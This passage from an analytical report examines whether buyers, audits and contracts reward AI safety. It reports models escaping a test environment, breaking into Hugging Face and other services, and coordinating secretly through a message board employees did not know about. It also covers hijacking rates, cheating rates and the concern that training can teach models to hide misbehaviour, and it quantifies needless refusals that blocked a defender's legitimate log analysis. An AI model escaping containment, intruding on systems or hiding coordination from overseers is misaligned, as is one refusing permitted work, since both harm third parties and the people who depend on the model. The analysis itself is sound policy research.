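| Google | 8.0% to 62.8% | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) | Failed against FAR.AI's attacks |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | – | Failed against FAR.AI's attacks |
| Moonshot | 10% or more | 64.7% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Attempted offensive hacking in government tests |
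| Z.ai | 10% or more | – | Attempted to develop attacks in government tests |

These results do not show convergence, but two developers do well wherever they appear in the table. Competition and government pressure are both possible reasons. The order to suspend Fable 5 in June followed reports of a way around the model's hacking safeguards, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). The American government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards. These are the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July. But government pressure in June cannot be the whole explanation, because FAR.AI credits the best safeguards to more than a year of steady investment.

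Governments have published few comparisons of this kind. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that UK AISI's publications covered only American systems until 2026, and that American tests of Chinese models were slow and sporadic. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers still sometimes get only days to test a model before its release.

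### What safeguards cost honest customers

Scale AI's *Fortress* tests models with more than 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one. Each model gets one score for harmful answers and another for needless refusals, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score for misuse resistance but nobody would buy it.

Needless refusals will usually outnumber justified ones, because most customers are honest. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that its cautiously tuned safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If they trigger in 4% of sessions and one session in 1,000 is malicious, at least 39 of every 40 triggers affect an honest customer. Anthropic softened the effect by passing risky requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level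 model for general use* (2026).

OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff wanted to use AI to work out what the intruder had done by analysing a log of more than 17,000 events, which contained real attack commands. They first tried leading models hosted by commercial providers, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

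Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* describes an interview in which Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said that Fable 5 was among the models the company tried and that the process was also slower and more expensive. GLM-5.2 also let Hugging Face keep the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house, so the company might have preferred an open-weight model even without the refusals.

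GLM-5.2 would work with attack code without being given a reason. This helped Hugging Face but worried CAISI, because it is useful to attackers as well as to defenders reading logs. A buyer who judged the two kinds of model by that week's experience would have concluded that weak safeguards were a selling point.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, drew roughly that conclusion. He argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handled easily, and that the limits only made America less competitive. A race model would predict this argument, though the race here is between countries as well as companies. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also said that defenders need tools that don't refuse, but Forlini points out that the company's business depends on open models. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure,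 writing that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

### Who pays for the safeguard

The providers that blocked Hugging Face's logs hindered a customer that had done nothing wrong. They had an incentive to do so, because a provider that helps an attacker may face a scandal or another government order, while one that refuses a defender loses a little revenue. Z.ai instead released a model that served defenders well but exposed third parties to the risk that criminals would use it too.

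Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to make it less useful to attackers. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without this precaution. The Next Web gives the previous model's score as 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro still kept more than four-fifths of the other version's gain over that model.

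This method suits an open-weight developer, which cannot monitor users or update safeguards once users have downloaded the model. Teaching a model knowledge it never learned is much harder than switching off its refusals, although a determined user could do it with further training. But every user gets the weaker model, including a company that wants to find flaws in its own software, and that company cannot apply for the stronger one.

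Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend the limits of AI's hacking ability. It also had commercial and political reasons. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the release, and Moonshot was considering a share sale in Hong Kong, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). Moonshot must have begun removing the material before the draft rules came out, since training a large model takes longer than a week, but it may have expected them. Removing the material probably lost Moonshot few sales, because it kept the general coding skills that most customers wanted, and few of them would miss nine points on a hacking test.

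Moonshot's decision to give up some performance to protect strangers fits the simple theory badly. In Gray Swan's test, attackers hijacked the same model 64.7% of the time, a weakness that mainly endangers Moonshot's own customers. If customers could see and reward safety, fixing that weakness should have been more urgent than protecting strangers.

Anthropic instead sells the same model under two names with different safeguards, as its *Made with Fable 5.1* explains. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only through programmes that vet customers. OpenAI also restricts its most capable hacking models to vetted users, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

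With this arrangement, the developer vets its customers. A hospital's security team can get the full model, while an anonymous fraudster gets the restricted one, so the developer loses fewer specialist customers than it would with a single strict version. The developer has to pay for the vetting, and honest customers who don't qualify or didn't apply in time also get the restricted model. For example, a small company that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night can't wait for Anthropic to check its credentials before responding.

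Vetting also lets Anthropic respond to complaints without loosening the safeguards for everyone. Complaints do have an effect, since Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. A better filter can please these customers and still stop as many criminals, but a looser one would please them just as much, and they could not tell which one they had.

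### Whether safer models sell better

The evidence on whether buyers reward safety is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic do best on most of these tests and earn many times as much from AI models as Moonshot or Z.ai, as one would expect if buyers rewarded safety. But Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in August, after the British and American institutes had published their warning. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, but CAISI notes that the company's market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July.

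Customers first rushed to buy Kimi K3 before the warning appeared, so that rush is not evidence that they ignored it. Price may explain much of the demand. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that businesses were increasingly questioning the cost of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Investors in Z.ai may have cared about growth and never read about its safeguards.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how many people use open-weight models. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so Z.ai earned nothing from each query. Conversely, much of Google's income comes from search and advertising, so its total sales are a poor guide to demand for Gemini.

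Even with perfect sales figures, six developers would be too few to settle the question. If sales and safety were unrelated, the two developers with the highest sales would still be the two safest in one case out of 15. Counting every model separately would not help much, because models from the same company share staff, training methods and customers.

Success may also cause safety, since a company with more revenue can afford more testers and better filters. Or a third factor may cause both, such as skilled researchers who build models that are more capable and better behaved. But the most capable models aren't always the safest. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, in late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on most tests of general ability but trailed its rivals on safety, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind in ability and came first on safety.

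Changes in scores over time would be more informative than a single ranking. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top". If it does, developers with bad scores should lose customers or improve, as restaurants in Los Angeles did once diners could see their grades. Gray Swan would have to keep some scenarios secret to tell real improvement from practice on the test. It launched the tracker in December 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured either effect.

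## How AI buyers respond to safety failures, in spending, surveys and contracts

A public scandal can show sooner than Gray Swan's tracker whether poor safety drives away a developer's customers. OpenAI had one in July 2026, when models it was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's sales over the following months give some idea of whether buyers punish a developer for a failure that mainly hurts others.

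### The breach at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught an AI agent attacking its systems. It had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The models were taking an internal test of their ability to study attack methods. They escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI has not named. OpenAI did not notice at the time, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI staff later said that the agents had cooperated for months through a message board that employees did not know about.

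Hugging Face CEO Clem Delangue saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that he wanted the details of the attack released, and $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences.

Customers normally cannot tell whether a developer's containment works, but those who followed the news learned from OpenAI's announcement that it had failed. The breach therefore mostly tests the other problem, whether buyers who know about harm to third parties act on it. The victims were other companies, and ChatGPT worked as well after the breach as before. Customers did have one selfish reason to worry, since a developer that loses track of its own agents may also sell agents that are hard to control.

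### What the breach cost OpenAI

OpenAI used 3 million hours of chip time to investigate, and its AI tools searched more than 7 billion log entries. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, asked three experts on AI infrastructure what the chip time was worth. They put it between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip, and Forlini thinks $7 million is a safe guess. The estimate excludes the cost of staff and lawyers. OpenAI may have spent nothing extra on computing if it used chips it would otherwise have used for research.

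OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion, or about $74 million a day, so the investigation cost it between one and five hours of revenue.

Slower research probably cost OpenAI more than the investigation did. In August an OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and introduced safeguards that increase the computing power needed for parts of training by an average of 20% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Unlike the cost of the investigation, the extra computing expense recurs with each training run.

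It is not clear how much of this was a response to the breach. OpenAI told reporters that the breach had made the safeguards more urgent, but that they were not a direct reaction to it. OpenAI's rules also required a pause once it had rated Astra, a model not involved in the breach, a "critical" hacking risk. Forlini expected the company's handling of the breach to affect the price of its planned share sale. OpenAI's sales were growing when it made these changes, so it was not reacting to a loss of customers, though it may have feared one.

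Customers also can't tell whether OpenAI follows its new rules. Under these rules, staff are supposed to pause a training run immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. In September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. Unless staff had judged the alert to be false, that was about two hours longer than the rules seem to allow.

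### Whether customers left

Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, tracks which AI companies its business customers pay. Its data cover card and invoice payments by more than 70,000 American businesses (Ramp Economics Lab, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, 2026). The table shows the share of these businesses that paid each developer. Some of the June and September figures are approximate because they come from subtracting a reported monthly change.

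| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI (later SpaceXAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 39.5% | 41.0% | – |
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | 3.1% |
| July (breach disclosed) | 39.7% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% | – |
| September | 40.6% | 43.7% | 4.1% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | 6.3% |

OpenAI's share did not fall in any month after the breach. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* says that OpenAI underperformed in July, and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* says the same about August, but OpenAI was already falling further behind Anthropic before the breach. Anthropic's lead grew by 1.4 points in June alone, and by only about 1.1 points in July and August together.

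For comparison, OpenAI's share fell by 2.9 points in April, when there was no similar scandal, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp has since changed its method, so the April level can't be compared with those in the table, but the fall shows how much the figures can move for ordinary reasons.

These data rule out a mass departure, but a small one could easily go undetected. If one in a hundred of OpenAI's business customers had left because of the breach, its share would have fallen by 0.4 points, which a good month could offset. Losing 1% of revenue would cost OpenAI about $100 million a quarter at its third-quarter level, more than six times the highest estimate of the investigation's cost. Enough customers could therefore have left to give OpenAI a real financial reason to be more careful without visibly changing Ramp's figures.

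A customer can also punish a developer without cancelling. In October, 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for some AI. Given the shares that paid OpenAI and Anthropic, at least 28.6% of businesses, or about half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both. A business that pays both could move most of its work to Anthropic and still count as an OpenAI customer.

Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of its customers' AI spending fell from 49.9% in June to 30.0% in July, while Anthropic's rose from 47.6% to 67.9%. But Slash's index of total AI spending more than doubled that month, from 474 to 990. If the index and the shares cover the same spending, the amount going to OpenAI rose by about 25%. OpenAI did not admit responsibility until 21 July, so most of the month's spending came before customers could blame it. Slash calls the monthly figures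 volatile.

Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reported from early third-quarter data that OpenAI was again growing faster than Anthropic. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed this to OpenAI's appeal to software developers, and thought Anthropic's Fable model was suffering because of its price and data storage rules. The full August figures did not confirm OpenAI's recovery, but September's did. The explanation did not involve the breach in either case.

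### Other reasons for OpenAI's growth

OpenAI's revenue rose by 18% from the first quarter to the second, according to *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026). In the third quarter, which included the breach, it rose by about 50% to $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin). Revenue was still rising two months after the breach. By the end of September OpenAI was earning at an annual rate of about $50 billion, or $4.2 billion a month, compared with an average of $3.3 billion a month over the quarter.

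This does not mean that customers were indifferent, because several other things happened at the same time:

- OpenAI had new products. Eight days after the company admitted responsibility, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, credited July's growth to the GPT-5.6 models, the business agent ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex, according to Quartz (2026).
- It cut prices. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* gives this as one reason for the recovery, along with competitive models and a sharper focus on agents.
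- Its rivals had similar incidents. Anthropic looked through its own records after the breach and found three cases of its AI doing the same kind of thing, and eWEEK mentions others involving Meta's models.
- Customers had few alternatives. By one estimate that eWEEK cites, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had nearly 90% of the business market at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's revenue grew by around 47% in the same quarter, almost exactly as fast as OpenAI's. Anthropic had grown by more than 140% in the previous quarter, so the two companies' growth rates converged. They should have diverged if the breach had driven many customers from one company to the other. The companies count revenue differently, but this affects growth rates less than totals.

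Buyers might also have blamed the whole industry, as American car buyers apparently did with German brands after the Volkswagen scandal. One possible sign is that monthly AI spending per employee fell by 9.7% in August, the first full month after the breach, among the 1% of Ramp's customers that spend the most. Ramp thinks summer holidays and falling prices are more likely causes. By October, their monthly spending per employee had reached $10,200, up from about $8,000 in July, so any general loss of trust was brief.

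Consumers kept paying too. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter, a slightly larger share of its users than in the second, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Opinion and spending can move in opposite directions, though. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. The survey covers matters such as AI's effect on jobs, so it does not measure how people reacted to the breach.

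### When a careful decision may have cost more

OpenAI's revenue growth stopped in the autumn, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Its annualized revenue at the end of November was still about $50 billion, roughly 20% below its internal target. The article partly attributes this to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" some things about the model and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's test, but nobody could have known that until December.

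Revenue had been flat since about the end of September, so GPT-6.2, which came out in mid-November, cannot explain the start of the stall. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the flagship it had planned for October, around the time the stall began, and released a cheaper model for routine work that month instead. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have lost more sales by holding back an unsafe model than by letting its models break into another company.

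OpenAI's revenue fell short of its target by about $1 billion a month. If the cancelled launch explains even a tenth of that, it cost OpenAI about $100 million a month. But the timing is weak evidence that the cancellation caused the shortfall. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian 2026) reports that the average price of AI use fell by 21% in a month, which would hold revenue down even if customers used more. Google's and SpaceXAI's products were also gaining ground, and OpenAI's target may simply have been too optimistic. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly and that its annualized business revenue doubled in the third quarter.

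Falling prices also reduce the future profits that make a reputation worth protecting. OpenAI already had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, by its own adjusted measure.

SpaceXAI's growth is harder to reconcile with the idea that buyers reward safety. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid the company, which makes Grok, rose by 2.2 points in October, the largest gain of any developer. In July, Grok had failed FAR.AI's test of resistance to misuse. Kharazian attributes SpaceXAI's success to a good coding product and a popular agent. Most buyers had probably never heard of FAR.AI's test. Even those who had would lose little by ignoring it, because it measured how useful Grok would be to criminals rather than how well it would serve a business.

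### What buyers say about safety

Surveys ask buyers directly what matters to them, though investors in AI companies run most of them. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, has asked businesses why they change models. Willison (2024) quotes the results for 2024, when security and safety came first:

| Reason for changing | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety (2024); security and compliance (2025) | 46% | 22% |
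| Price | 44% | 36% |
| Performance | 42% | 61% |

The 2025 figures are from the firm's later survey, as reported in heise's *Changing of the guard*. The wording changed between the surveys, so the apparent drop in concern about safety may not mean that buyers stopped caring about it within a year. A company that cares whether a model gives dangerous advice might well tick "safety" and not "compliance". The answers could also reflect what was scarce. If every leading developer offers acceptable security, buyers don't need to switch to get it, however important it is.

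The second survey, *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), was also small, with just over 150 technical leaders. Only 11% of respondents (about 17 people) had changed vendor in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same developer and 23% had made no change. Menlo Ventures concludes that teams tend to stay once they have committed to a platform.

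High switching costs make reputation less effective, because a developer has less to fear from customers who stay after a scandal. The problem may be growing. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, surveyed 100 large companies in 2026 and found that switching was becoming more expensive. It also found that many of OpenAI's customers were still using older models that worked well enough.

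An earlier a16z survey differed from Menlo's on buyers' priorities. SaaStr, a site for software companies, summarises it as finding that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy among buyers' criteria in 2025. Both surveys may be right, since a buyer can use security to decide which vendors to consider and performance to choose among them. SaaStr also reports that companies used public rankings such as LM Arena to make their first selection. a16z itself describes more rigorous evaluations and more attention to where a model runs.

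"Security" in these surveys seems to mean mostly who can see the buyer's data, which is affected by where the model runs. None of the reported answers separates the buyer's own security from misuse resistance or containment. A company that ranks security first may want a developer that never leaks its files but have no opinion about whether the model would help someone attack a hospital.

Ramp called Fable 5 the most capable model on the market, but a month after its release it made up only 6% of the tokens (units of text in which developers measure use) that businesses bought from Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at about half the price, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Both models had withstood FAR.AI's attacks, so buyers who chose the cheaper one gave up no misuse resistance that the test could detect. But if many buyers will not pay double for better performance, which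 they can judge for themselves, a developer would struggle to charge them much more for safety they cannot judge.

### Keeping agents away from risky work

Buyers who doubt an AI agent can give it work where mistakes do little damage, instead of finding a safer agent. Sierra Ventures, another investment firm, surveyed more than 100 business leaders for *How Are CXOs Actually Using AI in 2026?* (2026). It found that 77% ranked software development first among uses for agents, and nobody put customer-facing or security work first. Respondents were most confident where they could measure and undo the results.

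This caution gives developers a commercial reason to make agents more reliable. A developer that convinced buyers its agents could safely handle customers' accounts would gain a new line of business. That is a stronger incentive than the threat of losing a few existing customers after a scandal, and it exists even without a scandal. But developers would benefit from anything that convinces buyers, and a few months without trouble may be enough. As the rule of three shows, such a short record would be poor evidence about rare failures.

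Buyers may already be becoming less cautious. Kharazian reports that customer service and support teams' share of the AI spending Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Some of these teams were probably buying chatbots that talk to customers, and the breach, which happened between those two months, does not seem to have discouraged them. The two sources do not directly conflict, because Sierra's leaders did not rule out customer-facing work and a support team can also use AI internally. Still, companies are moving agents closer to work where a mistake affects someone outside the company.

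### What buyers ask developers to promise

A contract can cover some of what a buyer cannot inspect. The contract term that attracted the most attention in 2026 was about the buyers' own data. Anthropic told users of Fable that it would keep their data for 30 days, and Kitson reports that customers criticised this. Developers can use such records to investigate misuse, so the rule may protect people other than the customers. Immediate deletion would protect buyers' secrets but leave the developer with less evidence about what its model did.

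The breach gave buyers another reason to worry about their data. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems*, an essay addressed to newsrooms, points out that AI companies ask customers to share more and more private information. It blames OpenAI for failing to isolate its models and Hugging Face for having a database the models could break into. On this view, a failure that harmed a third party is evidence of how carefully AI companies would guard a customer's files.

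eWEEK advises buyers to ask whether a vendor can document its containment tests and its response to incidents, instead of accepting a policy statement. The law firm behind Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* expects customers, insurers and boards to ask which system took an action, under whose authority and with what permissions, and whether logs exist to reconstruct it. Most organisations, it says, cannot confidently answer such questions about their own AI systems.

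A buyer could also ask for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the buyer's losses or the legal claims that others bring against the buyer. The table shows who each kind of promise would help.

| What the buyer asks for | Risk it addresses | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on keeping data | Leaks of confidential information | The buyer and people named in its files |
| Logs of an agent's actions | Disputes about who caused a failure | Mainly the buyer, sometimes victims |
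| An indemnity | The buyer's losses and legal claims | The buyer, and victims who sue it |
| Records of containment tests | Models escaping during development | Mainly outsiders |

Only the last of these would have addressed the Hugging Face breach, and it is the one a typical buyer has least reason to demand. An indemnity can help a stranger indirectly, because a victim who sues the buyer is more likely to get paid. But no customer was using the models in the breach, so Hugging Face had no customer to sue, and a promise OpenAI made to its customers would normally have given Hugging Face nothing.

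A few very large buyers might still be able to get test records that a typical buyer can't. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Many of them are technology and finance companies, which could afford specialists to read the records and are important enough to developers to demand them. Smaller customers would benefit if the developer then tested every model more thoroughly, but the large buyers would presumably focus on failures that could hurt themselves.

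### Whether scandals make developers safer

After the breach, some people concerned with AI safety argued that it had raised the commercial value of safety. A developer spends on safety until the next improvement costs more than it saves in lost sales, investigations and trouble with governments. A scandal makes people more aware of the danger, so the next one would cost the developer more, which justifies spending more to prevent it.

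Suppose a developer's models have a 10% chance each year of breaking into another company, and halving that chance costs 1. The public would find out about 90% of such incidents, and the developer would lose 20 from each one that became public. Halving the chance therefore saves 0.05 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.9, slightly less than it costs. If a scandal raises the loss per public incident to 50, the saving rises to 2.25 and the developer pays for the improvement.

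Suppose that a second kind of failure, such as the model giving fraudsters better advice than it should, is just as likely and just as harmful, but that the public would trace only 5% of cases to the developer. Halving the chance of this failure also costs 1, but it saves the developer only 0.05 before the scandal and 0.125 afterwards. The developer would have to expect a loss of 400 from each public case for the spending to be worthwhile. A scandal over the first kind of failure can therefore lead to a lot of safety work without reducing the second kind.

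The developer could also save 2.25 by halving the chance that the public hears about a break-in, without preventing any break-ins. Hugging Face itself found the intruder, which made OpenAI's involvement harder to keep quiet. Incidents that stay inside a developer's own network are much easier to hide. A subtler version of this problem is that training a model until it stops showing obvious signs of misbehaviour may teach it to hide those signs.

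Work to prevent one kind of failure sometimes also prevents the other. An agent that uses a customer's computing power for tasks nobody authorised wastes the customer's money, and the same tendency could be dangerous in a more capable agent. OpenAI's new monitoring should likewise catch more than a repeat of July's breach. eWEEK quotes Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, as saying that the new measures are probably enough to stop current agents from causing harm if OpenAI implements them well. He was less sure that OpenAI could keep up as its models improve.

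Customers have the least interest in reducing the largest risks, because a single purchase hardly affects those risks. Even a buyer who badly wanted to prevent a global catastrophe might do as much good by supporting published safety research, which every developer can use, as by buying a safer product.

Some advocates worry that preventing small, visible incidents could backfire, because these incidents alert governments to dangers that customers will never pay to prevent. On this view, a developer that prevents only the embarrassing failures leaves governments with less warning of catastrophic ones. But the incidents that provide this warning also harm companies like Hugging Face, and nobody can be sure that the next one will be small.

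## Whether audits, disclosure rules, insurance and liability can stand in for inspection

After a scandal, a developer has the most reason to prevent failures that the public would trace to it. Audits, disclosure rules, liability and insurance could give it a reason to prevent other failures too. Audits and disclosure rules tell buyers or a regulator what they could not find out for themselves. Liability makes the developer pay for harm, even if none of the people harmed are its customers. Insurance can do some of both, because an insurer examines a company before covering it and charges more if it finds a danger. This works only if the insurer can estimate the danger.

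| Instrument | Does it help buyers who cannot see a property? | Does it protect people outside the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Yes, if the auditor is competent and honest | Only if someone who reads the report can punish the developer |
| Disclosure rule | Yes, for the facts it covers | Only if someone who reads the disclosure can punish the developer |
| Liability | Partly, by compensating them | Yes, if victims can prove who harmed them and the developer can pay |
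| Insurance | Partly, if they can see what the insurer charges or requires | Yes, if the developer is liable in the first place |

### How Gujarat repaired its pollution audits

The best evidence on auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the most polluting ones have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the results unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

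The system looked strict on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, could disqualify any who filed false reports, and barred audit firms from working for the same factory more than three years in a row.

The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
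- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, much as restaurant scores in Los Angeles bunched at the lowest score that earned an A. The new rules cut the share of false readings to about 6%. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones improved most.

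Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Higher pay alone is also unlikely to explain it, since Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while pay rose by only 21,000. They introduced the changes together and cannot say how much each one contributed, but they argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, repeat measurements do less good if a factory can still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract.

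The pollution harmed the factories' neighbours, and customers could ignore it. The audits helped because their results went to a regulator that could close a factory or cut off its electricity. An equally truthful report on an AI model's misuse resistance might change little if only customers read it.

The engineers in Gujarat also knew what to measure, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI model can fail. But AI is easier to re-check in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for another evaluator to test, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day.

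### Why paying only for faults can fail

One apparently simple option is to pay auditors for each fault they find. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators. A private regulator can invest in good tools and staff or save the money, and the companies see which it chose before deciding how careful to be.

In a hypothetical example, thorough testing costs an auditor 10 and catches a careless developer 80% of the time, while superficial testing costs nothing and catches nobody. The government pays the auditor 20 for each careless developer caught. If developers were careless however they were audited, a thorough auditor would expect to earn 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6. But a developer that expects a thorough audit will take more care, so the auditor finds nothing and loses 10. The auditor therefore does better to test superficially,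 and the developer stays careless.

Bova and colleagues recommend always paying auditors, except when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. With a fee of 20, a thorough auditor then keeps 10 after expenses, even if it finds nothing. A superficial one keeps the full 20 unless the government discovers what it missed, so thorough work earns more only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. The government therefore still needs some ability to check models itself. In Gujarat, the engineers' repeat visits provided this kind of check.

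This result comes from equations and simulations, and it depends on developers knowing how thorough their auditor is. If they couldn't tell, some would stay careless and a bounty would be worth more to a thorough auditor. In the model, generous payments can also slow down products that were never very dangerous.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), the accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

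Trump called his AI accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The accord names no agency to supervise the companies and does not settle what an auditor has to test, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor may start work before there are any standards to check against, and the audit has no stated deadline. Board committees are also meant to review compliance by the end of January, but the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says only that the companies "will aim"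 to hold those meetings.

| | Gujarat's old rules | Gujarat's new rules | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | Not stated; the developer does the hiring |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | Not stated; presumably the developer |
| Who repeats the tests | Nobody routinely | Independent engineers | Nobody named |
| Who can punish a bad result | The regulator | The regulator | No outside body |

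The accord thus resembles the rules that failed in Gujarat, but without a regulator. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) points out that a developer could keep its promise by hiring a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or by agreeing on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave both possibilities open.

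A central pool need not be expensive. A levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's third-quarter revenue alone would have raised about $10 million. There are also enough evaluators to assign at random, since NPR cites an estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Gujarat managed with about 40 audit firms for hundreds of factories. Finding evaluators with enough expertise and no ties to the companies would be harder. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people who know enough have probably crossed paths with the developers during their careers.

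Someone would also have to assign auditors to companies, and a politically controlled assigner could send lenient ones to favoured companies. Trump administration officials have been wary of the best-qualified evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development, and David Sacks has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked officials at the government's testing centre to report informally to one of its own offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

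### An unpaid review on OpenAI's terms

In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of its employees. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to companies under a separate business relationship. METR, another evaluator, says it takes no payment from AI companies. But it depends on them for access to unreleased models and for free computing power, and it has acknowledged that this encourages it to stay on good terms with them.

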